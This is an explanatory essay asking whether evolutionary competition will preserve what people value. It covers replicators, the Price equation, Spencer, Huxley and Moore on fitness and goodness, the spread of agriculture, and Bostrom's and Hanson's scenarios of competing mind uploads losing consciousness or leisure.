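# Can evolution be trusted to preserve what people value?

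## What does it mean for information to replicate and be selected?

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some members leave more offspring than others and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed the idea in 1858 to explain how living things come to suit their surroundings, but it applies to other things too. Genes are copied, and so are habits, jokes, business routines and computer programs. If anyone ever manages to run a human mind on a computer, minds will be copied as well. Wherever copies vary, and the variations affect how many more copies are made, some kinds can become common while others become rare.

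The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and others have asked where such a process would lead if it continued for a very long time. Evolution has so far produced creatures that are conscious, enjoy things and love one another. But a kind that copies itself well need not be one that anyone would value. To judge whether evolution will keep producing creatures that people value, we need to know what selection does and doesn't do.

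### Replicators and interactors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. The faster deer escape predators more often and leave more fawns, which tend to be fast too, so the average deer gets faster over the generations. The deer and its genes play different parts in this. The deer meets the wolf and lives or dies. A fawn is not a copy of its mother, but the genes she passes on stay more or less intact.

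The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in the 1970s for the thing that leaves copies, and he called the organism that carries it, such as a deer, its "vehicle". In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins's replicators had two roles, making copies and interacting with the environment. He called anything in the second role an "interactor". An interactor interacts with its environment as a single unit, and its success or failure determines how well its replicators spread.

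Dawkins defines a replicator broadly, as anything in the universe that is copied. The replicators that matter for selection are those he called active, whose own features affect how many copies they leave. It also matters whether the line of copies can continue indefinitely, as it can for the DNA in a hen's egg but not for the DNA in her wing, which is lost when she dies.

Replicator and interactor are roles, and one thing can fill both. Hull allowed that a gene sometimes does. Not everyone accepts that evolution needs strict copying. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that similarity between generations is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out this objection and several others. The objection is strongest outside biology, where a habit or an idea rarely passes from one person to the next unaltered.

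### When selection happens

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation). Some types survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment (differences in fitness). A type's fitness is the number of copies or offspring it is expected to leave in that environment. Parents who do well tend to have offspring who do well (heredity). Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three conditions hold.

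He pointed out how little these conditions assume. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as through chromosomes. They do not even require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are still under selection, because the faster strain's share of the total keeps rising even though neither takes anything from the other.

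Philosophers have since found that the conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for a population to change. A population can meet them and stay the same if selection holds two types in balance. A population can also change without meeting them. For example, if two types leave equal numbers of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster breeder spreads. Samir Okasha found that a trait may fail to spread even when parents with the trait leave many offspring on average and offspring on average resemble their parents. This can happen if the parents with large families are the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. Whether a trait spreads therefore depends on how the number of offspring each parent leaves is related to the character of those offspring.

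The peppered moth is a textbook example of genetic selection. Dark moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the bark on which the moths rest by day, and since about 1970 they have rapidly become rare again. The usual explanation is that birds eat whichever form stands out. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment that the biologist Michael Majerus designed to answer sceptics of this explanation. The genes for colour are the replicators here and the moths are the interactors. Biologists measure the strength of such selection with a coefficient s, the fraction by which one type's fitness falls short of the other's. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* collects several estimates: about 0.33 in favour of the dark moth during its rise, an average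 of 0.11 against it during its decline, and only 0.01 to 0.02 against dark forms of the spittlebug, a small sap-sucking insect, in a warming climate. The dark moth was the fitter type in one century and the less fit in the next, so fitness depends on the environment and does not measure a type's worth.

Some of the best records of replicators not made of genes come from Facebook. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced thousands of texts that users had copied from friends' status updates into their own between 2009 and 2011, more than 460 million copies in all. The site had no "share" button yet, so people copied by hand and often changed something. One text began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. About 89% of its copies were exact, and the rest introduced a change.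 When somebody changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", people who copied that version passed on the new wording, which is heredity in Lewontin's sense.

Some wordings were also copied more than others. A number of texts came to include a taunt of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who" have some good quality "will". Variants with that pattern averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 for variants overall. Adamic and colleagues observed these texts without assigning the wording at random, so part of the gap may reflect who chose to use it. If the taunt does help a text spread, it does so by appealing to the reader's pride, since it adds no information about the text's subject, such as health care or bullying.

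The second non-genetic case involves no people. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) filled simulated environments with random programs and set them no goal. Programs able to copy themselves tended to appear, though in one very simple programming language none ever did. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with about half a million random programs, each 32 bytes long. In every round, a few programs had one byte changed at random. The system then joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair, and put the resulting bytes back in the two programs' places. The system had no built-in way to copy programs, so a program spread only if its own code happened to write itself over its partner.

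Cicala and colleagues added a test in which each program was assigned a polynomial to work out. A correct program had a 100% chance of being picked for pairing, minus any deduction for slowness, and one that failed had a 30% chance. Programs that could solve their problem but not copy themselves were always overwritten eventually. The first successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell, because they overwrote programs that could solve problems and had no room to solve any themselves. Later a more compact copier appeared that needed only a few bytes. It took over, and problem-solving recovered and grew in the bytes left free. This happened because the compact copier withstood random damage better, which favoured it even in runs without the test, and because the experimenters had made programs with correct answers more likely to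 be paired.

### The Price equation

Okasha's point, that fitness and the character of the offspring have to be taken together, has an exact form. George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, published it in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait that a parent has, and w is the parent's fitness, the number of copies it leaves. A bar means the average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is no such tendency. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its copies. E is an average over all parents, and the factor w gives more weight to those with more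 copies.

The average trait changes for two reasons. Parents with different amounts of the trait leave different numbers of copies, which is selection. Copies also differ from their originals, through error, learning or design, which is transmission change. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates this with one of Price's own examples, a shopper choosing apples. If she takes only the best, the average quality in her basket is higher than in the shop because of selection. If she bruises every apple while choosing, the drop in quality is transmission change.

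The Price equation can't predict anything until one puts in numbers. Critics have compared it to a footballer who, asked how his team will win, replies that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison and answers that a child who is new to football needs to be told exactly that. The equation defines selection for anything that leaves copies, and separates it from any other causes of change.

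Suppose half of a population keeps up a pastime, such as singing, that takes a little time and energy. Singers leave 1.9 copies each and those who drop the pastime leave 2.0, so average fitness is 1.95. Score a singer as z = 1 and a non-singer as z = 0, so that the average of z is the share who sing. If every copy is faithful, the singers' share after one round is 0.5 × 1.9/1.95, or 48.7%. In the equation, the transmission term is then zero, and the covariance is −0.025, which divided by 1.95 gives a selection term of −1.3 percentage points. If this repeats, the ratio of singers to non-singers shrinks by 5% a round, and after about 90 rounds singers are 1% of the population.

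Now suppose 5% of the non-singers' copies take up singing again, perhaps because they hear a tune and like it. Selection still lowers the share of singers by 1.3 points in the first round, as before, but transmission change adds 2.6 points. The share therefore rises to 51.3%, even though singers are still the less fit type.

The singers' share of the population, p, settles at 20 times the conversion rate, u. Each non-singer leaves 2.0 copies, of which 2.0 × (1 − u) stay non-singers. The non-singers' share holds steady when that number equals the population's average fitness, 2.0 − 0.1p, which gives p = 20u.

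| Share of non-singers' copies that take up singing (u) | Singers after one round, from 50% | Singers in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.7% | 0% |
| 1% | 49.2% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 51.3% | 100% |

The 20 is 1/s, where s is the proportional reduction in fitness. Here s is 0.05, because 1.9 is 5% less than 2.0. Geneticists know the same result as the balance between mutation and selection. Frank writes it as q = μ/s in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*: a harmful gene persists at a frequency equal to the rate at which mutation recreates it, divided by the amount it reduces fitness. If singing halved a person's fitness, a conversion rate of 1% would keep only 2% of the population singing. When the reduction in fitness is small, a modest conversion rate keeps many more people singing indefinitely.

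Selection, then, removes a trait that reduces copying only where nothing restores the trait. But selection may also act on whatever restores it. Suppose a new kind of non-singer appears whose copies never take up singing. It leaves 2.0 non-singing copies, while the ordinary kind, with a conversion rate of 1%, leaves 1.98. The new kind spreads, fewer non-singers convert, and singing eventually disappears. The 20% is secure only if selection can't act on the source of conversion, or if being open to singing brings some other advantage that makes up for the lost copies.

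Transmission change can also eliminate what selection favours. If singers instead leave 2.0 copies and non-singers 1.9, but 6% of the singers' copies forget how to sing, each singer leaves only 1.88 singing copies. Each non-singer leaves 1.9 non-singing copies, so singing dies out despite its advantage. In human culture, transmission change may have a larger effect than selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that well-designed traditions may owe more to the changes people make as they pass them on than to selection among traditions.

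Luck also matters, because fitness is an expected number and actual numbers vary around it. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on natural selection, gives the rule of thumb that a difference in fitness, s, outweighs chance only if s times the population size is at least one. A 5% disadvantage therefore needs a population of at least 20, and a disadvantage of one in a thousand needs at least a thousand. Many things that might seem to compete, such as states or very large firms, do not number in the thousands. We need evidence to know how strongly selection acts on firms and cultures, because that can't be derived from the equation.

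### Three meanings of "what people value"

Singing represented anything people might be sorry to lose. But "what people value" can mean at least three things, and an argument that is sound for one may fail for another.

"What people value" can mean what they want now. This is the easiest meaning to find out, since we can ask people or watch what they choose. But these wants are often mistaken, because people want things out of habit, because of false beliefs, or because they have never come across anything better.

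"What people value" can also mean what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. A smoker who wants a cigarette may, on reflection, want to stop wanting it. Someone who has never heard music doesn't want it, but might come to value it above most other things. Nobody can observe these wants directly, and two people who reflect equally well may end up wanting different things.

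The remaining meaning is what is valuable regardless of what anyone wants. Many people believe that an animal's agony is bad even if no one, anywhere, minds it. Moral realists hold that there are truths of this kind. Constructivists, in the broad sense, hold instead that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so for them the inquiry has to stop at some version of the first two meanings.

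The differences matter because wants also vary and get copied. Suppose the non-singers lose the wish to sing as well as the habit, and eventually nobody sings or misses singing. That is a loss by the standard of what people want today, but not by the standard of what they will want then. On reflection, people today would object if they care about singing itself, but not if they care only that everyone has what they want. If singing is valuable regardless of what anyone wants, its disappearance is a loss that no one alive then would notice, unless selection somehow tracks what is valuable, which is disputed.

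The question is whether selection, without intervention, would keep what people value in any of these senses or replace it with whatever leaves the most copies. For each thing people might hope to keep, such as consciousness, enjoyment or love, this means asking whether its bearers leave fewer copies because of it, how many fewer, and whether anything that selection cannot remove would bring it back.

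## Why have people trusted evolution to lead somewhere good?

For most of the Earth's history, as far as anyone knows, nothing on it could think or care about anything. Life began with simple replicators, whose descendants include animals that see, remember and suffer, and one species that talks, reasons and sometimes looks after strangers. Nobody planned this, so anyone who doubts that unguided selection can produce things worth having has to account for how it happened.

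Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, sets out the optimistic case before arguing against it. Biological evolution led from unconscious life to creatures with minds, language and reason. Culture and technology then made change faster, and over the past few hundred years people have come to live longer, produce more, know more and organise themselves better. World life expectancy at birth was about 30 years in 1800 and is now above 70. The long-run trend has been towards more complexity, knowledge, consciousness and coordination, and Bostrom is willing to call that progress.

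Optimists also have reasons to think selection might favour what people value. In many environments, an animal that foresees danger tends to outlive one that doesn't. Cooperation often helps too, because cells that work together, like people who hunt or trade together, can do things they couldn't do alone. Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) argues that both the history of life and human history show a trend towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against such a trend in *Wonderful Life*.

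### Spencer's law of progress

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer built a system on this kind of optimism, starting before Darwin published. In *Social Statics*, Spencer (1851) argued that society has laws as fixed as those of physics, and that people who try to profit from injustice will fail in the end. He wrote that slave owners had expected enormous profits, yet slave countries were poor and free labour turned out cheaper. Despite its conquests, rents and trade monopoly, the East India Company was some £50 million in debt. British silk makers languished behind protective duties, and their trade more than doubled within fourteen years of a cut in those duties. If Spencer was right, competition between societies would weed out injustice without anyone having to plan it.

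But he chose his cases selectively, and slavery had lasted for thousands of years by then. Economic historians have since concluded that slavery was profitable for planters in the American South, where it took a war to end it.

Spencer also argued more generally that evil comes from a poor fit between creatures and their conditions. Because living things adapt to their conditions, he thought, the misfit must shrink and evil must eventually vanish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* confirms that he regarded progress as a necessity. He seems to have grown less sure that evil would vanish. The contents page of *Social Statics, abridged and revised*, which he prepared in 1892, lists a chapter called "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil". The argument has a gap in any case, because a creature can adapt to conditions that are bad for it or for others, as tapeworms have.

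In later work Spencer extended the idea to the whole universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* quotes his definition of evolution as "a change from an incoherent homogeneity to a coherent heterogeneity". Things start out alike and loosely connected, then grow more different and more dependent on one another, as the cells of an embryo do, or the trades in a growing town. He applied this to morals in *The Data of Ethics*. The Spectator's 1880 review of the book reported that for Spencer, good conduct is the more evolved conduct and bad conduct the less evolved. In his account, as populations grow, people have to live closer together, and peaceful industry replaces fighting. Conduct in its last stage of evolution therefore consists of cooperation and mutual aid, which most people already call good.

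### Fitness and goodness

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, replied to this way of thinking in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral feelings had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." People can't determine which feelings to act on by learning how they came to have them.

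Thomas Huxley blamed some of this trust on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He called the workings of nature, including the struggle for existence, the "cosmic process". He contrasted it with an "ethical process", in which law and morality restrain the strong and help as many people as possible to survive. He thought society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, and that people had some hope of success because they had already turned a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog.

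Huxley went too far when he wrote that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what succeeds in the struggle for existence. Bees and wolves do well by cooperating. Huxley conceded as much in a note, where he compared the ethical process to a steam engine's governor, which limits the engine's speed and is itself part of the engine. So Spencer had good reason to think evolution can produce cooperation. But it also produces theft and murder, and people need a standard other than success to tell which of its products are good.

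The philosopher G. E. Moore made the logical point ten years later, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer had argued that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, then claimed to have shown that they were better, without justifying that step. Moore thought people miss this gap because they half believe that "good" means whatever nature tends toward. This was one case of what he called the naturalistic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that he saw the fallacy in any view that denied that goodness is a simple property that can't be analysed in non-moral terms, including the hedonism of Jeremy Bentham.

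Moore granted that Spencer had another argument, which doesn't depend on what "good" means. Spencer held that more evolved conduct produces more life, that life is pleasant on the whole, and that pleasure is good. But it doesn't follow that more evolved conduct is better. A thousand people who each have one unit more pleasure than pain have a total surplus of 1,000, while a hundred people with a surplus of 20 each have 2,000. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters should prefer the hundred, but a process that multiplies life would lead to the thousand.

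People still confuse three claims that this dispute helps to distinguish. The first is that "good" simply means "fit". The second, more cautious claim is that fitness is evidence of goodness, so when one way of life displaces another, we have some reason to think the new one is better. The third is only that evolution happens to produce good things.

Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal on Earth. The germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be good. If "good" meant "fit", saying this would be a contradiction, like calling a man a married bachelor. It isn't a contradiction, so "good" and "fit" differ in meaning.

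The plague is a less conclusive objection to treating fitness as evidence of goodness. If success in itself were such evidence, news of the plague's spread should raise our opinion of it at least slightly, and it doesn't. A defender could answer that evidence sometimes misleads, just as a high price is some evidence that a wine is good even though some expensive wines are bad. But price is evidence only because many buyers look for quality. Fitness would need a similar link to goodness, and to find one we would have to look at how a particular type gets copied. A deer that leaves more fawns because it is healthy succeeds for a different kind of reason than a Facebook text that spreads by taunting its readers.

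The plague doesn't refute the claim that evolution happens to produce good things, since one bad outcome is compatible with a good record overall. Moore saw no fallacy in the claim either, but he warned that it can't replace ethics, because people have to judge which of evolution's results are good before they can say it has made progress. They also can't assume that every feature of a more evolved creature is an improvement just because the creature is better on the whole.

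### What past progress can show

Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that past progress is a good reason to expect evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. The name comes from Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who insists through one disaster after another that all is for the best. Bostrom objects that the progress may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, it may not continue.

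The objection about luck depends on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence reaches us only if someone is there to observe it. Suppose, he says, that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can wonder about it. Observers on the remaining planets would see what we see, a long history in which life survived every disaster and grew more intelligent.

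To see what this does to the evidence, imagine a million planets on which life has begun, and compare two theories about them.

| | Life's prospects are good | Life's prospects are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce observers | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a randomly chosen planet has observers | 90% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an observer looks back on a successful history | 100% | 100% |

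An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent life there would have strong evidence that life's prospects are good, because the discovery is 900 times more likely if that theory is true. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had produced observers, and everyone on such a planet sees a successful history whichever theory is true. So Earth's history gives us no reason to prefer either theory.

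Some philosophers reject this last step. They hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, and their rule would restore the factor of 900 in favour of good prospects. An objection to this rule is that it would let someone become almost certain that the universe is full of observers without looking at anything.

The selection effect can explain only what observers need in order to exist. Intelligent creatures that felt little joy or affection might have evolved, and they too could have looked back on their history. The existence of love is therefore some evidence about what evolution tends to produce, unless intelligence required love, as it may have if clever children need years of devoted care. The selection effect also can't explain the gains since 1800, because people would still have been here to notice if life expectancy had stayed at 30.

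Those gains are less clearly evidence about selection. People discovered how diseases spread, taught one another, and adopted vaccines and sewers largely because they wanted their children to live. Much of that is transmission change guided by human aims. Bostrom adds that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, which has helped make those countries rich but does not maximise the couples' fitness. So some of the best evidence for progress comes from a period when people were not doing what selection would favour.

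The objection that progress may stop doesn't depend on luck. A healthy child almost inevitably grows taller for well over a decade, and then stops. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore distinguishes natural selection, a law about what happens under given conditions, from progress, which happened on Earth because the conditions were right. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to decline or human extinction. Natural selection favored dark peppered moths, for example, only while the soot lasted.

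Bostrom raises a less familiar worry. He argues that evolution could keep producing more complex and more capable things and still eliminate what people value, for instance by favouring agents that are not conscious or never do anything for fun. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and a return to simpler forms of life. He doesn't predict that evolution will eliminate what people value, and claims only that the evidence supports agnosticism better than confidence.

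### The rise of agriculture

A trend that looks smooth over millions of years can include long stretches in which life gets worse. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes the spread of farming as one such stretch. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger. They tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Hunter-gatherers gradually moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone lived in farming societies.

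Early farmers were nevertheless more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, according to research Assadi cites. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity and nobody at the time could have. If a valley can feed either a hundred healthy foragers or a thousand hungry farmers, the farmers will probably end up with it. Moore's point about quantity of life was hypothetical, but it may describe how most people came to live.

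The evidence about health comes mainly from bones and teeth. At many sites, early farmers were shorter than earlier foragers and had more tooth decay and more signs of anaemia and infection. The pattern varies by region and crop, and archaeologists disagree about how to interpret it. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues described what they called the osteological paradox. A disease marks the skeleton only if the person lives long enough for the bone to change, so someone killed within days may leave an undamaged skeleton. More damage among farmers could therefore mean that they were sicker, or that more of them survived being sick. The difference in height is harder to dismiss, although ancestry also affects height, and early farmers and foragers often had different ancestors.

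Researchers also disagree about how farming spread. Assadi considers competition for territory a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence. Ancient DNA has since shown that farming reached much of Europe with migrants from what is now Turkey, which fits his account. In parts of the Near East, though, the first farmers descended from local foragers, who must have taken up farming themselves. Some may have had good reason to, since a family that planted a little grain might eat better that year. But after everyone had done the same and the population had grown too large to go back to foraging, they would all be worse off, an outcome no one had chosen.

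As an optimist can point out, farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and the change may have been good on balance. But these benefits came thousands of years later, so most of them can't explain why farming spread. Anyone judging the change after its first few thousand years might have concluded that it was bad on balance. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He says such a future need not be bad, but farming suggests that it can be bad for a very long time.

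### When evolved traits serve people's ends

Evolution is still a good engineer. The human eye and immune system work better than anything people could have designed, and attempts to improve on them often backfire. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) examine how far this respect for nature should go when considering human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve healthy people. They suggest asking of any proposed improvement why humans have not already evolved that way. If nobody can find a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

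Evolution sometimes can't produce a change that would be useful. No organism can grow diamond teeth, because the chemistry of living cells is too weak to make them. The appendix can become fatally infected, but selection can't eliminate it through gradual shrinking, because a smaller appendix becomes infected more often. Selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. With a 10% advantage, it needs 92 generations.

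Some evolved trade-offs were sensible for conditions that no longer exist. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce but is a light one for people who now eat too much. A craving for sugar and fat helped people survive lean times, but in a rich country it makes them ill.

The remaining answer is that fitness and human values differ, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance. The two overlap a good deal. People value health and good eyesight, which help them survive, and musical talent, which may once have helped them attract mates. But people also value contraception, which selection was very unlikely to produce. They want their pleasures to last, but they soon get used to what they gain and want more. Jealousy, anxiety and despair make many people miserable, though these emotions may have helped their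 ancestors reproduce.

This gives a reason to be cautious about tampering with traits that serve both fitness and human ends. It gives much less reason to trust where selection will lead next, because how far the two overlap depends on conditions, which change. Even in the conditions to which humans were best adapted, the overlap was incomplete. Bostrom and Sandberg ask why people did not evolve to be more compassionate, and suggest that someone who spared enemies and helped strangers would have left fewer descendants. Selection could have removed such compassion even if it made the rest of the band better off.

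## How could competition remove what people value?

If selection held back compassion in our ancestors, it might one day act against other things people value. Bostrom describes two futures in which it does. In one, nobody is conscious any more. In the other, conscious workers never rest or do anything for its own sake. He calls an agent "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, if it is conscious and spends time on things like friendship and music because it enjoys them or finds them meaningful.

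His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some agents will lack consciousness, or have no interest in enjoyable or meaningful activities.
2. Their copies will mostly resemble them.
3. In future conditions, some of these agents will leave more copies than eudaemonic agents do.
4. Nothing will cancel that advantage before it has had time to work.
5. So eudaemonic agents will die out or shrink to a tiny share of the population.
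6. Either outcome would be a terrible loss.

The first four lines are empirical. The fifth follows from them by arithmetic, and the sixth is a value judgement. Bostrom thinks the first is safe to assume, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. He is unsure whether such agents would leave more copies: "We do not know that a dystopian scenario is the default evolutionary outcome."

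If the four empirical premises are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. Neither figure is high enough to justify predicting the loss, but so much is at stake that even a 6% chance is too high to trust evolution without intervening.

### The outsourcers

Both futures involve mind uploading. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, work out how the neurons connect and simulate the brain on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Bostrom assumes that such an "upload" could be conscious, and that it would then matter as much as a biological person.

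In the first scenario, some uploads make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to separate the parts of a mind that handle particular tasks, which Bostrom calls modules, and to connect modules from different minds. A module built to a common standard works with more of the others, so it earns more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of keeping its own, and a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an executive module, which scans its goals and makes its decisions. Some uploads prefer to think for themselves, but they work less efficiently and gradually lose out to those that rent modules.

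By the end, the economy consists of modules and clusters of modules that feel nothing, though some are far cleverer than any person. Bostrom compares them to companies. We don't suppose that a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it, and we close it without remorse when it stops being useful to anyone. Unlike today's companies, the modules have no people in them, so the society might be immensely rich without anyone there to benefit.

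The early steps are familiar and harmless, since people have handed arithmetic to calculators without becoming any less conscious. The scenario ends badly only if uploads also replace whatever makes them conscious with rented services that do the same work without being conscious. That depends on whether consciousness does something useful that nothing else could do as efficiently.

Outsourcing may also have an economic limit. Bostrom mentions the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms do much of their work themselves because buying it on the open market adds the costs of finding suppliers, haggling and drawing up contracts. Keeping the parts of a mind together may be more efficient for similar reasons. If a mathematical module works well only with a language module tailored to it, the most efficient bundle of modules might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom allows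 for this but sees no strong reason to expect it, because the human bundle suits brain cells, which nobody can copy at will or rewire freely, and uploads wouldn't have those limits.

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares what competition might do to people with what happened to viral RNA in a laboratory experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to multiply, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 rounds they had lost more than four-fifths of their length, because they no longer needed to infect a cell, build a protein coat or produce the enzyme that copied them, which Spiegelman supplied. The experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly remove what a new environment makes unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether consciousness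 is unnecessary.

### All work and no fun

In the second scenario the workers may stay conscious. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, philosophy, parenting and sport among the things that arguably give life much of its meaning. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors leave descendants. If the fittest way of life in future is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", uploads who want nothing else will multiply until those who make time for leisure are rare.

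The drudges might not be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that the owners of an upload could adjust its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. It would therefore be a mistake to judge its mood by how we would feel in its place. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood made it most productive.

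People around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, so moderate happiness may have been useful up to now. But it was useful to hunter-gatherers on the savannah, perhaps only because a cheerful manner made them look healthy and popular. Bostrom thinks the best mood for most jobs could be joyful eagerness, which might make this world a kind of paradise, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He imagines someone running on a steep treadmill who won't get a break until they die in 49 years. He presents this as a possibility that nobody can rule out.

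Others are more certain that competition would remove what people value. Scott Alexander, in an essay reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, wrote that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves "necessarily" removes whatever is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why anyone would copy ordinary people when they could copy the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with hardly any life outside work. Hanson is more optimistic, predicting in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence and be "basically happy". In a discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, he added that uploads need not feel pain, hunger or cold and could live in surroundings that would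 look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that uploads would have such comforts only as long as the comforts didn't distract them from work.

Alexander's "necessarily" is too strong. A rested worker may do better work, and one who loves her colleagues may be less likely to cheat them, so some leisure and affection could make workers more competitive. Competition would remove them only if editing could produce the same benefits without them. Hanson's cheerful view also overlooks people who value love or art for its own sake. They would think a world of workers who adore drudgery had lost nearly everything of value, even if people who think only pleasure matters could welcome it.

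### Why the present is a poor guide

These futures may seem far-fetched because people today clearly don't try to have as many children as possible. A man with that goal would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our desires evolved in older conditions and have not adapted to contraception and the welfare state. According to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who find that births are already too few to sustain the world's population and expect it to peak in 2056.

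If technology and society stood still for long enough, Bostrom would expect this to reverse. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, and customs could change faster than genes. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects contraception, once averaged nine children per woman, and Bostrom (2009) notes that they have kept growing although many members leave. With nine children per family, a group grows as long as more than two of them survive, stay and have equally large families. But Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s, so such a custom may not last the centuries it would need to take over.

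High incomes may be temporary too. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when workers earn more than they need to survive, more of their children live, and the extra workers bring wages back down. Output has outgrown population for the past two centuries, but Hanson argues that it can't do so forever. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Spreading through space would not help enough, because even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that volume.

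Spare wealth lets people do things that selection would otherwise eliminate. Assadi adds that technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to outcompete the others before conditions change again. If growth and invention slow down, selection may become stronger again. Fifteen years after his essay, Hanson admitted on Overcoming Bias that he had given little thought to how painful this might be.

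### What fast copying would change

Biology also limits how fast the human population can grow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. A copy of an upload is a skilled adult as soon as it starts running. If a thousand uploads doubled their number every week, they would number more than eight billion after 23 weeks, while a world economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

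Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out how copying uploads would affect wages. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. A lender offers to buy the hardware for a copy. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still earn enough to find life worth living. Each new lawyer pushes fees down a little, but the copying continues until fees reach the lowest level that any such upload will accept. This requires only a few uploads who reason like her, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep fees high. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain may be copies of one woman. If another trade pays better, lenders can finance a copy while it learns that trade.

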